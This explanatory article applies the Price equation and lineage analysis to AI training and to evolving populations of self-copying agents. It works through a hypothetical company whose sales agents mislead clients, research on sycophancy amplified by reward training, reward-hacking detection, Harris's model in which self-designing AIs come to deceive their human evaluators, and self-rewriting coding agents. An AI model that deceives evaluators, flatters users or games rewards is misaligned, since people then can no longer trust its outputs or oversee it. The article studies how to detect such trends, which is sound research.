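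The second experiment tracked traits that are not visible in the text. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that represents a model's internal activations as a combination of a few *features* out of many thousands, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Soubki and colleagues applied one with 32,768 features to layer 12 of 24 in Qwen3.5-2B-Base. An answer's trait score was a feature's highest activation anywhere in the answer.

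The researchers picked 15 features before training: the five with the strongest positive correlation with correct answers, the five with the strongest negative correlation, and five with almost no correlation. The model then trained on school-level word problems for 20 updates, in three separate runs. Only the layers after layer 12 could change, so a given text always produced the same activations at layer 12. The transmission term was therefore zero by construction.

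Features that started with a positive correlation generally rose, and those with a negative correlation generally fell. For these ten features, predicted and measured changes per update had a correlation of 0.98, and the line relating them had a slope of 1.02, so the predictions were also about the right size. Most of the change happened in the first three to five updates, although the share of correct answers in training kept rising, from 16% at the start to 63% at the end. The experiment shows that the accounting works on internal traits, but it does not show that training spread a worrying trait, because Soubki and colleagues did not establish what any of the features represent.

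Real training usually changes every layer, so the same text can activate a feature more or less strongly than before. To measure this effect, Soubki and colleagues repeated the experiment with all layers trainable. The transmission term was on average 55% as large as the measured change for the five features that started with a positive correlation, and 2% as large for the five that started with a negative one.

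The split is useful here because a feature's average level can fall while answers with that feature become more common. This happened with one feature over the first three updates, when its average level fell by about 0.05 in every run. The selection term was about +0.10, but the new model responded less strongly to the same text, which contributed about −0.15.

Soubki and colleagues checked this result without probability ratios. They measured the feature's level in the old model on its own answers and on the new model's answers, and the difference was the selection term. They then measured the level in the new model on the new model's answers, and the difference from the old model's level on those answers was the transmission term. Both terms had the same signs as before in all three runs.

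Suppose the company monitors a feature that responds to deception, and the feature's level falls during training. If selection caused the fall, deceptive answers have become rarer, but if transmission caused it, the model may only be representing deception differently, and the company needs to recheck its detector.

### When the ratios become unreliable

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small changes in token probabilities compound. If every token in a 250-token answer becomes 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes 12 times as likely. A few answers with very large ratios can dominate the covariance.

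The *effective sample size* measures this problem. It is the number of equally weighted answers that would give about the same precision. In the feature experiment, 512 answers had an effective sample size of 369 to 485 between successive updates. But when all layers were trainable and the researchers compared the model before training with the model three updates later, the effective sample size of 512 answers was only 6 to 12.

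The average ratio is another check, because it should be close to 1. It was 0.94, 0.57 and 0.26 in the three runs of that comparison. An average well below 1 means the sample has missed many of the answers whose probability rose most, typically ones the old model rarely gave.

These answers were at most 256 tokens long, but models trained to reason often write thousands of tokens. If changes to different tokens are independent, making answers ten times longer raises the effective fraction of the sample to the tenth power. A fraction of 90% would fall to 35%, and the lowest fraction in the step-by-step comparison, 72%, would fall to 4%.

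For a trait of the text, the company can avoid the problem by having both versions of the model write answers and comparing the trait's averages. This shows how much the trait changed, but not the fitness of each answer. For an internal trait, the company can get the two terms without any ratios by having both versions read the answers.

### High reward and high fitness

The ratios require the later version of the model, so the method explains a change that has already happened. To forecast one, researchers have to replace the actual ratios with ratios they expect from the rewards. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, do this for a model trained to increase its reward without moving too far from its starting point. If the training reaches the ideal solution, each answer's probability is multiplied by e^(*βr*) and rescaled so that the total is 1. Here *r*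 is the answer's reward and *β* is the strength of the training. The change in any trait *z* is then

Cov(*z*, e^(*βr*)) / E(e^(*βr*)),

calculated on the untrained model's answers. Suppose 30% of a model's replies agree with a user's false belief, these replies earn a reward of 1, and corrections earn nothing. With *β* at 1, the agreeing share rises to 54%. If the model never agreed with the false belief to begin with, the share stays at zero whatever the reward.

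Shapira and colleagues then used publicly available reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies per prompt. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on about 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers also had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less common on the others. This procedure doesn't change the model's weights, so it tests the forecast for choosing among replies but not for training.

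Training can break the link between reward and fitness. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives that when plain gradient ascent adjusts the shares of several options, the push on each option is proportional to its reward minus the average reward, as in natural selection, but also to its current share.

Suppose a model gives a long correct answer 45% of the time, a short correct one 15% and a wrong one 40%. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0. One update with a step size of 1 gives the long answer a fitness of 1.18 and the short one a fitness of 1.05, although both received the same reward. Long answers spread among the correct ones only because they were more common to begin with. Rad and colleagues find the same effect in a simplified model of GRPO, where the correct solution with the highest initial probability eventually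 displaces all the others.

A forecast can also fail because of the optimizer, the procedure that turns scores into weight changes, so reward can't replace measured fitness any more than a benchmark score can. In theory, the covariance between each token's probability and its advantage (how far its reward exceeds the average) predicts how fast a model's answers lose variety. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between this covariance and the actual change in variety, and suggests that the theory assumes a simpler optimizer than the one in use.

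### Answers that earned no reward

Every test prompt in the two language-model experiments came from outside the training set, so the model was never rewarded for answering any of them, yet the estimated selection terms were large. Training changed these answers because the same weights produce all of a model's answers. In the mathematical model in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026), an update in one context shifts the odds in another by an amount that depends on how similarly the network represents the two contexts. If each context has its own parameters in that model, an update in one does not affect the others.

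Soubki and colleagues count spillover as selection because they define an answer's fitness as its probability ratio, whatever caused that ratio. This is consistent, but it stretches the meaning of "selection". If training on arithmetic makes the model's sales pitches more deceptive, deception and fitness covary positively among sales pitches, even though training never assigned rewards to them.

*PRICE-RL* (2026) describes an algorithm for designing biological sequences such as proteins. The algorithm splits each training update into selection, which changes the weight of variants the model already supports, and transmission, which shifts the model's support into new regions of possible sequences. It steers the ratio of the two towards a target and uses that ratio to detect *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. With a deliberately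 poor reward, the ratio triggered a warning in all 16 runs, on average 18.6 rounds before an alarm based on the variance of the reward estimates.

The two parts always add up to the whole update, but this is true of any split, so it does not show that the boundary is in the right place. The boundary is especially hard to draw for language models because they give almost every text some probability, so strictly speaking there are hardly any new regions to enter. If an answer's probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a thousand, Soubki and colleagues' definition counts this as selection with a fitness of a billion. *PRICE-RL*'s division would more naturally count it as transmission, but someone would have to decide how rare an answer must be to count as new.

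The company could also treat the model as a single individual with one successor, like each agent in the bidding experiment by Ying and colleagues. All change would then count as transmission. Many optimizers use *momentum*, which carries part of earlier updates into the current one. In his 2025 article on learning algorithms, Frank places momentum in the bias term, which he derives from the transmission part of the Price equation. Under Soubki and colleagues' definition, momentum's effect on the probability of a given text would count as selection.

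The choice matters most when someone uses the result to pick a remedy. Soubki and colleagues suggest lowering the reward for answers that show an unwanted trait. This can work if such answers appear in training. But if the company trains only on arithmetic, no answer contains a false promise to a client, so a penalty for false promises never applies. If the result were called "selection", the managers would look for a faulty reward for sales pitches, which doesn't exist. To fix the problem, they would have to add sales prompts to the training or change what the model learns from arithmetic.

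### Training with random rewards

A neutral control can separate the effect of the reward from the other effects of training. In reinforcement learning, this control gives rewards at random, so they cannot favour any kind of answer. Rad and colleagues' model predicts only drift in this case. The chance fluctuations shrink with the square root of the number of answers per prompt, so four times as many answers would halve them.

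Real models can behave differently. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also notes experiments in which training with random rewards did not reliably help.

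The cause of the gains from random rewards is still in dispute. One explanation is clipping, a limit on how far a single update can move a token's probability, which gives tokens that are already likely more room to gain. Another is that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given 60% of each problem's text, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. A third is that stronger models gain from random rewards for reasons unrelated to clipping.

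Correctness is a property of the text, so Soubki and colleagues' accounting would attribute all 29.1 points to selection. The random-reward run suggests that only about 8 of those points required the content of the rewards, but that estimate comes from subtraction, which is as inexact here as it was for the markets of Pilgrim and colleagues.

Soubki and colleagues did not train with random rewards. In the hint experiment, the versions with uninformative hints partly make up for this, because they show that training alone did not produce copying. The feature experiment has no such comparison, so some of the 15 features might have moved in the same direction under random rewards. To find out whether its rewards caused the rise in deception, the company could repeat the training several times with the same prompts, shuffling the rewards among each prompt's answers.

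## What lineage records show

A population of copied agents has a branching family tree, whereas in reinforcement learning each model has one successor. The company with the deceptive sales agents could trace every agent back to one of the 100 prompts it started with. Deception may have risen from 10% to 30% because one deceptive founder's descendants displaced the rest, or because deception arose repeatedly in lineages whose shares of the population hardly changed. The company could tell these cases apart from the family tree, even if the weekly averages were identical.

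### Change between lineages and within them

Suppose a population consists of two lineages, A and B, whose shares and average traits change as follows:

| | Share before | Share after | Average trait before | Average trait after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage A | 50% | 80% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Lineage B | 50% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Population | 100% | 100% | 0.40 | 0.34 |

The trait rose in both lineages but fell in the population, because the lineage with the lower values grew at the other's expense.

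If only the shares had changed and each lineage's average had stayed at its old value, the population's average would be 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.28, so displacement contributes −0.12. Multiplying each lineage's rise by its new share gives the effect of change within lineages, which is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = +0.06. The two parts add up to the observed change of −0.06.

This is the Price equation with lineages in place of agents. If the population has 100 members throughout, A's members left 1.6 descendants on average and B's left 0.4, and the covariance of these figures with the lineages' old averages is −0.12. The change within lineages replaces the transmission term, but it can also include selection inside a lineage. If some members of A left more descendants than others, that selection may have contributed to the rise from 0.20 to 0.25.

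Applying the equation again inside each lineage separates the two. Suppose the change took one round and the company has these records:

| Lineage | Parents | Trait of each parent | Descendants | Average trait of descendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 0.10 | 30 | 0.125 |
| A | 25 | 0.30 | 50 | 0.325 |
| B | 25 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.60 |
| B | 25 | 0.70 | 10 | 0.80 |

In lineage A, parents with the higher value left more descendants. If copying had been perfect, A's average would have risen to (30 × 0.10 + 50 × 0.30) / 80 = 0.225, so selection accounts for half of its rise and transmission for the other half. In lineage B, both groups of parents left equally many descendants, and transmission accounts for the whole rise. Weighted by the new shares, the parts are:

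| Part | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Selection between lineages | −0.12 |
| Selection within lineages | +0.02 |
| Transmission | +0.04 |
| Total | −0.06 |

If the company had parentage records for only one generation, it could calculate only a selection term of −0.10 and a transmission term of +0.04. If the trait is deception, the company would probably conclude that clients punish deceivers. But within lineage A, where agents share most of their founder's prompt, the deceivers left more descendants. Lineage B may have declined for some other reason, such as slow replies. Once A has displaced the other lineages, deception will rise if A's own average keeps rising.

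The split also depends on where the lineages begin. If each of the 100 agents counts as the founder of its own lineage, the whole −0.10 is selection between lineages. Anyone reporting the split should therefore state which round's agents were the founders. When the record covers many rounds, the selection and transmission parts within lineages still have to be calculated round by round.

### Why counting children can mislead

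An agent can have many children and still leave no lasting lineage. Suppose agents with prompt X win enough contracts to earn two copies each per round, but the prompt is so finely tuned that rewording ruins 60% of the copies, and ruined copies leave no descendants. Agents with prompt Y average 1.2 copies each per round, and rewording ruins 10% of those. The number of working agents in X's lineage falls by 20% per round, since 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, while the number in Y's grows by 8%. After ten rounds, 100 agents with prompt X would have about 11 working descendants, and 100 with prompt Y would have about 216.

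*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) describes an effect that biologists call "survival of the flattest". It treats fitness as height in a landscape. Most offspring of organisms on a tall, narrow peak land on the low ground around it, whereas most offspring of organisms on a lower but broader peak are still viable. The organisms on the broader peak can therefore outcompete the others, a prediction that, according to Harris, experiments with viruses have confirmed.

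Counting grandchildren or later descendants reveals the weakness of prompt X. But the longer the company waits to count, the more a lineage's size depends on luck and on later rewrites. If one of Y's great-grandchildren receives an excellent new opening line, the lineage will grow for a reason unrelated to Y. Counting descendants after one, three and ten rounds is therefore useful, because it shows whether the result depends on when the company counts.

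### Harris's model of lineages

Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, studied how lineages behave in the very long run. In his model, AI programs design their own successors, and people decide how much computing power each program's successors receive. That allocation is the program's fitness. Every possible program is a point on an infinite tree, and each program has fixed probabilities of proposing particular successors. The tree is directed, so the process never returns to an earlier program, whereas mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible.

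Start with one unit of program *n*, and let *Zₙ*(*s*) be the size of its lineage after *s* rounds. In each round, the size is multiplied by the average fitness of the lineage's current members. If *f̄*(*t*) is that average in round *t*, then

*Zₙ*(*s*) = *f̄*(0) × *f̄*(1) × … × *f̄*(*s* − 1).

The *lineage exponent* is the value that *Zₙ*(*s*)^(1/*s*) approaches as *s* grows. It is the lineage's long-run growth factor per round, which is the geometric mean of its average fitness over time. A lineage whose average fitness alternates between 2 and 0.5 has an arithmetic mean of 1.25 but an exponent of 1, because every doubling is followed by a halving. A lineage with a constant fitness of 1.1 will eventually displace it.

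In some lineages, the growth factor never settles to one value. For example, average fitness could alternate between 1 and 2 in stretches so long that each outweighs all the earlier ones. Harris therefore defines an upper and a lower exponent, the limits between which the growth factor keeps moving in the long run. He defines exponents for traits in the same way, using the total size of all programs with the trait.

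Suppose every program either has a trait or lacks it. If the lower exponent of the carriers is greater than the upper exponent of the rest, the carriers' share of the population approaches 100%, because a constant difference in growth factors compounds. For example, if two groups start at the same size and one grows by 10% per round while the other doesn't grow, the second group's share falls below 1% within 50 rounds. Similarly, a trait dies out if the upper exponent of its carriers is less than the lower exponent of the whole population.

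When the exponents are equal, these criteria don't determine the outcome. In one of Harris's examples, a lineage has a constant fitness of 1 and its rival has a fitness of *t*/(*t* + 1) in round *t*. Both exponents are 1, but the rival's size shrinks as 1/*t* and its share falls to zero.

A descendant can be fitter than its ancestor, but it can't have a higher lineage exponent, because its lineage is part of the ancestor's. In another example, the first program has a fitness of 1, its children are half a point better or worse, and the size of the change halves with each later generation. Its descendants can get arbitrarily close to a fitness of 2, which is also the first program's lineage exponent. A grandchild that is a quarter of a point worse than the better child has a fitness of 1.25, which is higher than the first program's, but none of its descendants can exceed 1.5. The grandchild's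 lineage may grow for a long time, but its share of the population will fall to zero.

A takeover in this sense does not require selection for the trait. In the earlier example where rewording turns 2% of honest agents' descendants deceptive, suppose nobody penalises deception and the population stays the same size. The honest group then has an exponent of 0.98 and the deceptive group an exponent of 1, so deceptive agents take over without leaving more descendants than honest agents do. Harris points out that a trait, unlike a lineage, can gain carriers from outside the group that already has it. A growing lineage is therefore better evidence of a difference in reproduction than a spreading trait.

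### Deception that adds to fitness

Harris also applied the model to programs that win computing resources partly by deceiving their human evaluators. Each program has a level of capability and a strategy for deception, which change independently from parent to child. Its fitness is the sum of their contributions.

In the model, average fitness can fall forever if every program designs a single, slightly worse successor. Harris therefore also assumes that fitness has a finite upper limit and that every program has at least a fixed probability, *η*, of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the original and only copies itself. He proves that average fitness then approaches the highest value that any reachable program attains or approaches. When fitness is the sum of contributions from capability and deception, it can reach its maximum only if both contributions do, so the population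 ends up as capable as possible and as deceptive as the reward for deception can make it.

The result depends on the assumption that deception gains resources without reducing capability. If misleading an evaluator took effort away from useful work, the fittest programs might not deceive. Researchers would therefore need to measure whether deception increases fitness, for example by estimating its selection gradient among equally capable agents. The theorem also doesn't establish how many rounds the process would take.

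Harris suggests allocating resources by performance on objective tasks instead of human judgement. This could remove the reward for deceiving people, but he notes that programs could still exploit flaws in the tests.

### What a finite record can estimate

The model leaves out much that happens in real populations. Its programs don't communicate, merge their code, or adjust their designs to one another or to people's behaviour. It also uses expected sizes, as if the population were infinite, so there is no drift. In a small population, the most promising lineage can disappear in the first few rounds. If each agent in a lineage leaves 1.1 descendants on average, and the number follows a Poisson distribution, a lineage that starts with one agent dies out about 82% of the time.

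No finite record can determine a lineage exponent, because the exponent depends only on what happens in the long run. A lineage can lead for 80 rounds and collapse in the 81st. A record does give the average growth so far. If the change in the two-lineage example had taken ten rounds instead of one, the ratio of A to B would have risen from 1 to 4 over those rounds. Since 4^(1/10) is about 1.15, A's average growth factor per round would have been 15% higher than B's. In a population of constant size, the shares give only such ratios. Predicting that B will die out requires assuming that the gap will persist, which is doubtful while the traits of both lineages are still changing.

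### The Darwin and Huxley Gödel Machines

Some self-modifying coding agents already have complete lineage records. The Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues starts with one agent and keeps every working descendant in an archive. A chosen parent examines the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code to create a child. Every agent in the archive has some chance of becoming a parent, however low its score. In a run on software repair tasks, 80 iterations produced one new agent each, and the best score rose from 20% to 50%.

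At iterations 4 and 56, an agent in the best agent's lineage scored lower than its parent. A program that kept only agents scoring higher than their parents would have ended the lineage. These lower scores may be partly noise, since most agents attempted at most 60 tasks, which gives a score a standard error of about six percentage points. This noise is another reason not to discard an agent after one low score.

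The Darwin Gödel Machine favours high-scoring agents as parents, on the assumption that better coders will also be better at improving their own code. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) challenge this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. Their system rates an agent by its *clade*, a term from the biologist Julian Huxley for an ancestor and all its descendants. An agent's *clade metaproductivity* is the expected score of the best agent in its clade when the run ends.

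That value is unknown during the run, so the program estimates it from the share of tests that all members of the clade have passed so far. Suppose the archive contains these two small clades:

| | Own tests passed | Children's tests passed | Pooled pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent P | 12 of 30 | 21 of 30 and 27 of 40 | 60 of 100, or 60% |
| Agent Q | 15 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 24 of 60, or 40% |

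Q itself scores higher than P, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine is more likely to choose P as a parent. The system draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred near that agent's pooled pass rate, and the agent with the highest number gets the next child. The distribution is wider for clades with few test results, so little-tested agents also have a chance of being chosen. The system tests promising agents more often than weak ones, which moves the pooled rate towards the scores of the clade's best members. *Who evaluates the evaluator* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes a later system that chooses agents by the same kind of estimate.

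### How well a score predicts descendants' success

After the runs finished, Wang, Piękos and colleagues compared each agent's rating with the best score among its descendants, leaving out the agent itself. They did this for their own system, for the Darwin Gödel Machine and for SICA, another self-improving coding agent. The two older systems rate each agent by its own benchmark performance. Where the table gives two correlations, the first counts all agents equally and the second gives more weight to ratings based on more tests.

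| Rating | Software repair | Polyglot, a set of coding tasks in several languages |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own performance, SICA | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Agent's own performance, Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.41 and 0.29 | 0.36 and 0.38 |
| Clade estimate, Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.51 and 0.78 | 0.87 and 0.63 |

An agent's own performance therefore accounted for only about 8% to 20% of the variation in its descendants' best scores. The clade estimate was a better predictor on both sets of tasks, though only slightly better on software repair when all agents counted equally. For this comparison, the researchers excluded the agent's own tests and the whole branch containing its best descendant from the clade estimate, which would otherwise have included part of the result it was meant to predict.

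Even so, these correlations are hard to interpret. An agent with more descendants has more chances to produce one with a high score. The programs gave more children to agents they rated highly, so the ratings would correlate with the best descendant's score even if all agents had equally good children. An outstanding agent is also the best descendant of its parent, its grandparent and often several earlier ancestors, so its score is counted repeatedly. The three systems also grew different trees, and some may have been more predictable than others.

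Giving every agent the same number of children avoids the first of these problems. *Beneath the Surface* did this in its four pools of agents and found that the highest scorer was never the best parent, but it followed the agents for only one generation.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a reason why an agent that performs well might not produce good descendants. Editing one's own code is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding may well get better at it, but getting better at writing poetry gives an agent no such advantage. Their system therefore combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. They evolved these pairs on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, then used them to develop agents that grade solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The transferred meta agent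 accounted for nearly all of the benefit. The ability to produce good descendants can thus be a trait of its own, which researchers can measure separately from performance.

### Rating an agent's promise and detecting selection

Clade metaproductivity forecasts how good an agent's descendants will be. It does not measure selection, because it doesn't count descendants or involve any trait other than the benchmark score. A clade of three excellent agents can therefore have a higher rating than a clade of 50 mediocre ones. To find out whether selection favours, say, agents that use many tokens, researchers still need each agent's token use and number of children.

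The rating can still cause selection, because the Huxley-Gödel Machine uses it to choose parents. Suppose agent P uses many tokens and its children do well for unrelated reasons. P's rating rises, so P has more children, and they inherit its high token use. High token use then becomes more common by hitchhiking, even if P itself scored poorly.

This also affects the tests for selection. When one agent scores well, all its ancestors become more likely to be chosen as parents, so shuffling descendant counts among individual agents would treat related events as independent. Researchers can instead use the program's selection rule to separate selection from drift. If they save the ratings before each choice, they can repeat the random draws thousands of times to estimate each agent's expected number of children.

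### Following the survivors back

Researchers can also use a pedigree to compare agents that have living descendants with those that don't. Suppose 30 of the company's 100 agents in week four have descendants in week ten, and those 30 misled clients in 18% of their statements, compared with 12% for the other 70. Deception was then associated with lasting success, though something correlated with deception could be the cause. The agents compared must come from the same week, because otherwise a rise in deception over time could look like a difference between successful and unsuccessful agents.

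The survivors' own line of descent can make an unbiased mutation operator look biased. Suppose the rewording model is equally likely to raise an agent's deception by five points or to lower it by five, and clients reward the increases. The surviving agents' ancestors will then mostly show increases, and someone who looked only at them would wrongly conclude that the rewording model is biased. The missing decreases are in the branches that died out. Published histories of self-improving agents often describe only the path to the best agent. Such a history helps explain how that agent came to work as it does, but it is a poor sample of what the mutation operator usually produces.

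The number of ancestors gets smaller further back in the lineage. If all the agents in week ten descend from four agents in week two, the comparison for week two includes only four successes, however large the population is.

### Comparing sister lineages

Two lineages that start from the same parent make a better comparison than two picked at random. Suppose rewording made one of a parent's two children much more deceptive but not the other. The two lineages share all their history before the split, so both start from the parent's tone, speed and usual arguments. If the more deceptive child has 12 descendants five rounds later and the other has five, the difference can't come from a trait that both inherited unchanged.

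The rewrite that made one sister deceptive may also have changed other traits, and one lineage may have grown larger by chance. The company therefore needs many pairs. Suppose the deceptive lineage is the larger one in 10 of 12 pairs. If deception had no effect, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 4% of the time. Pairs must not overlap, because a pair inside a larger pair's lineage would contribute some of the same descendants twice.

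In an archive, sisters often differ in age, because a parent can have one child at iteration 10 and another at iteration 40. Their descendants should be counted over equally long periods, ideally the same period, starting when the younger sister joins. The comparison also works only if other side effects vary from pair to pair. If the rewording model speeds up replies whenever it adds false claims, comparing more pairs will not separate the effect of the false claims from the effect of the speed.

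The company can also create sister lineages on purpose by making a deceptive and an honest version of each of several parents and letting them all evolve under the usual rules. The rewording model stays on, unlike in the competition test with exact copies, so this experiment also shows whether a deceptive prompt still works after several rounds of rewriting. Prompt X from the earlier example would lose here, even though it would win a short competition between exact copies.

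### Counting origins and expansions

Researchers can also mark every point in the pedigree where a trait appeared in an agent whose parent lacked it, then track how fast each new lineage grew. If deception arises 15 times but none of the new lineages grows unusually fast, that suggests a transmission effect. If it arises only four times but each new lineage expands quickly, selection is the more likely cause. Frequent origins and rapid expansion together suggest that both contribute.

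Even without selection, a few lineages grow large by luck, and how fast they grow depends on the system, so unusually fast growth has to be judged against neutral runs. If only one new agent in ten founds a lineage of 20 or more in the neutral runs, then four out of four origins of the trait doing so is far more than chance would explain. The count must include origins that left no descendants, so an archive that omits rejected offspring will make the trait look more successful than it was.

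Repeated origins alone are not evidence that a trait is useful, because a rewriting model tends to repeat the same changes. Measurement error can also create false origins. If the company calls an agent deceptive when it misleads in more than 25% of its statements, an agent with a true rate of 24% may score above the threshold on one test and below it on the next. Retesting parents and children near the threshold would remove most of these false origins.

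A trait can also pass between lineages without leaving a trace in the tree. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, an agent that failed a task studies the record of an agent from another lineage that attempted the same task, then rewrites its own code. If the other agent succeeded, the rewrite can adopt what made it succeed. The program attaches the child only to the lineage of the rewritten agent, so a borrowed trait looks as if it arose independently. In *Hyperagents*, the meta agent has access to the whole archive, so a child may draw on any earlier agent. A log of which records the rewriting agent read would show where borrowing was possible.

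### Why one lineage is one observation

Suppose that 80 of the company's 100 agents are deceptive in week ten, and all 80 descend from a single founder. Because they share a founder, they count as one observation, and everything else they inherited from the founder's prompt has spread just as far as deception. If three of 12 founders were deceptive and all 12 were equally likely to take over, a deceptive one would take over by luck a quarter of the time, however large its lineage became.

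Repeated runs provide more observations. Suppose each of ten runs starts with 12 new founders, three of them deceptive, and a deceptive founder's lineage takes over in seven runs. By luck alone, deceptive lineages would take over in at least seven runs only about 0.4% of the time. The founders have to be new each time. If the runs all start from the same 12 prompts, one deceptive prompt that is also quick could win seven times because of its speed.

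A large lineage can still provide further evidence if the trait changes within it. For example, if some branches stop deceiving while others continue, each independent loss of deception provides another pair of sister lineages to compare.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine's run on software repair, many later innovations built on agent 24, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a key innovation. That is plausible, but the agent's first few children may also have done well by chance. Because the system is software, researchers could restart the archive from the moment agent 24 appeared, several times with its new feature and several times without it, and compare how far its lineage expands. The obstacle is time, since a single full run took about two weeks.

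## What can be inferred when the trait cannot be measured

Comparing deceptive lineages with honest ones requires knowing which agents deceive. The company may not know this, either because it kept no transcripts or because it cannot check what its agents told clients. Other evidence can still help, ranging from descendant counts alone, which are the least informative, to a detector that is sometimes wrong, which comes close to measuring the trait itself.

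### Descendant counts alone

The *opportunity for selection* is the variance of relative fitness, and it limits how strong selection on any trait can be. Crow (1958), in *Some Possibilities for Measuring Selection Intensities in Man*, proposed it for human populations. If *V* is the variance in the number of descendants and *w̄* is the average number, it is

*I* = *V*/*w̄*².

Crow showed that if all descendants had exactly their parents' fitness, average fitness would rise by the fraction *I* in one generation. For example, if four agents leave 0, 1, 1 and 2 descendants, *w̄* is 1 and *I* is 0.5. If those four descendants reproduced as their parents did, they would leave 1, 1, 2 and 2 descendants, an average of 1.5, which is 50% more than the previous generation's average.

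The limit on other traits follows from the definition of the selection differential as a covariance. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and a correlation can't exceed 1. If *σ* is the trait's standard deviation, the differential *S* therefore satisfies

|*S*| ≤ *σ*√*I*.

In the four-agent example of the Price equation, the traits were 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, which gives a *σ* of 0.158. √*I* is 0.707, so the limit is their product, 0.112. The true differential was 0.100.

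The limit is useful even if nobody has measured the trait, as long as its range is known. A trait that lies between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, which occurs when half the agents score 0 and half score 1. With the same descendant counts, its differential is therefore at most 0.354. The differential is largest if every agent with more descendants than average scores 1 and every agent with fewer scores 0, which here gives a tighter limit of 0.25.

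Under the company's scheme, 20 agents have a fitness of 2, 60 have a fitness of 1 and 20 have a fitness of 0, so *I* is 0.4. If deception rates have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, selection can move the average by at most 6.3 points a week. The observed rise of two points a week is well within this limit. If the average had risen ten points in one week, at least 3.7 of them would have come from something else, such as the rewording model. The same reasoning applies to every other trait, including those that *The opportunity for sexual selection and the evolution of non-responsiveness to pesticides* describes as "difficult or impossible to measure".

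The value of *I* depends on when counting begins. Crow divided *I* into a part due to early death and a part due to unequal fertility, and the first part is the ratio of deaths to survivors. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's run on software repair, 51.3% of offspring passed the admission test, so this part was 48.7/51.3, or 0.95. Counting only admitted agents leaves it out, and a trait that helps offspring pass the test could then spread unnoticed.

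Luck also makes descendant counts unequal, so a large *I* is not evidence of selection. Waples and Reed explain in *Null models for the Opportunity for Selection* that if each descendant's parent is drawn at random from the population, *I* is about 1 divided by the average number of descendants. With an average of one descendant, luck alone gives an *I* near 1, or 0.75 in a population of four, which is higher than the four agents' 0.5.

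Biologists can subtract the part of *I* that luck would produce. *Partitioning variance in reproductive success, within years and across lifetimes* does this in an example with male black bears, which average 1.17 offspring a year. Their *I* is 7.74, of which luck accounts for 0.85. The remaining 6.89 estimates how unequal the bears' chances of reproducing were, but those chances can depend on age as well as traits. About 11% of the variation beyond luck came from differences between age groups. Age differences would also affect the estimate in archives that keep old agents.

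The subtraction doesn't work for the company, because its scheme fixes *I* at 0.4 even in a neutral control. Waples and Reed similarly point out that random deaths and deaths that depend on a trait contribute equally to *I*. The company therefore can't tell from one week's counts whether there was any selection.

### Success that runs in families

Counts from two generations are more informative. If something that agents pass on affects their success, the descendants of successful agents should be more successful than average. The *heritability of fitness* is the extent to which this is true.

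Suppose the company follows the 20 copies it made last week. Eight of them are now among the 20 best agents, nine are in the middle and three are among the 20 worst. If nothing they inherited mattered, about four would be among the best, and the chance of eight or more would be only about 2%. The copies' average fitness is 1.25 descendants, compared with 2 for their parents and 1 for the population, so the copies kept about a quarter of their parents' advantage.

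This also lowers the limit on lasting change. If only a quarter of the 0.4 variance in relative fitness is heritable, the heritable part has a variance of 0.1 and half the standard deviation of the whole. Selection can then produce a lasting rise in deception of at most 3.2 points a week instead of 6.3, provided the rest of the variation in fitness is unrelated to anything heritable.

Heritability can be low even when *I* is large. *Cancer incidence increasing globally* reports that very little of the variation in human fertility is heritable, even among couples who do not control the size of their families, citing a study of 7,503 births in historical Polish and American populations. In a population of agents, noisy tests would also lower heritability, because an agent that scores well by luck doesn't pass that luck on to its copies.

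Parents and offspring can also have similar success for reasons other than inheritance. If each copy takes over some of its parent's clients, a parent with easy clients will have successful copies whatever its prompt contains. Assigning clients at random would prevent this. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine, part of the resemblance between parent and child comes from the selection rule, because a child's good results raise its parent's rating and both then tend to have more offspring.

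Even with these problems solved, the company would learn only that something heritable affects success. The cause could be deception, speed, a polite opening line, or a combination of instructions that works only as a whole.

### The shape of the family tree

With a complete pedigree, researchers can also examine how lineages branch. Strong selection lets a few agents produce most of the next generation, so two living agents usually have a recent common ancestor. Without selection, old lineages tend to survive longer.

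Several numbers describe the shape of a tree. The *Colless index* measures imbalance and is the sum, over all forks, of the difference between the numbers of living agents on the two sides. If four agents are alive, the first fork in a balanced tree separates them into two pairs, while each fork in a lopsided tree splits off a single agent. *Mean pairwise distance* is the average number of forks on the path between two living agents.

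| Measure | Balanced tree | Lopsided tree |
|---|---|---|
| Colless index | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 14/6 = 2.33 | 13/6 = 2.17 |

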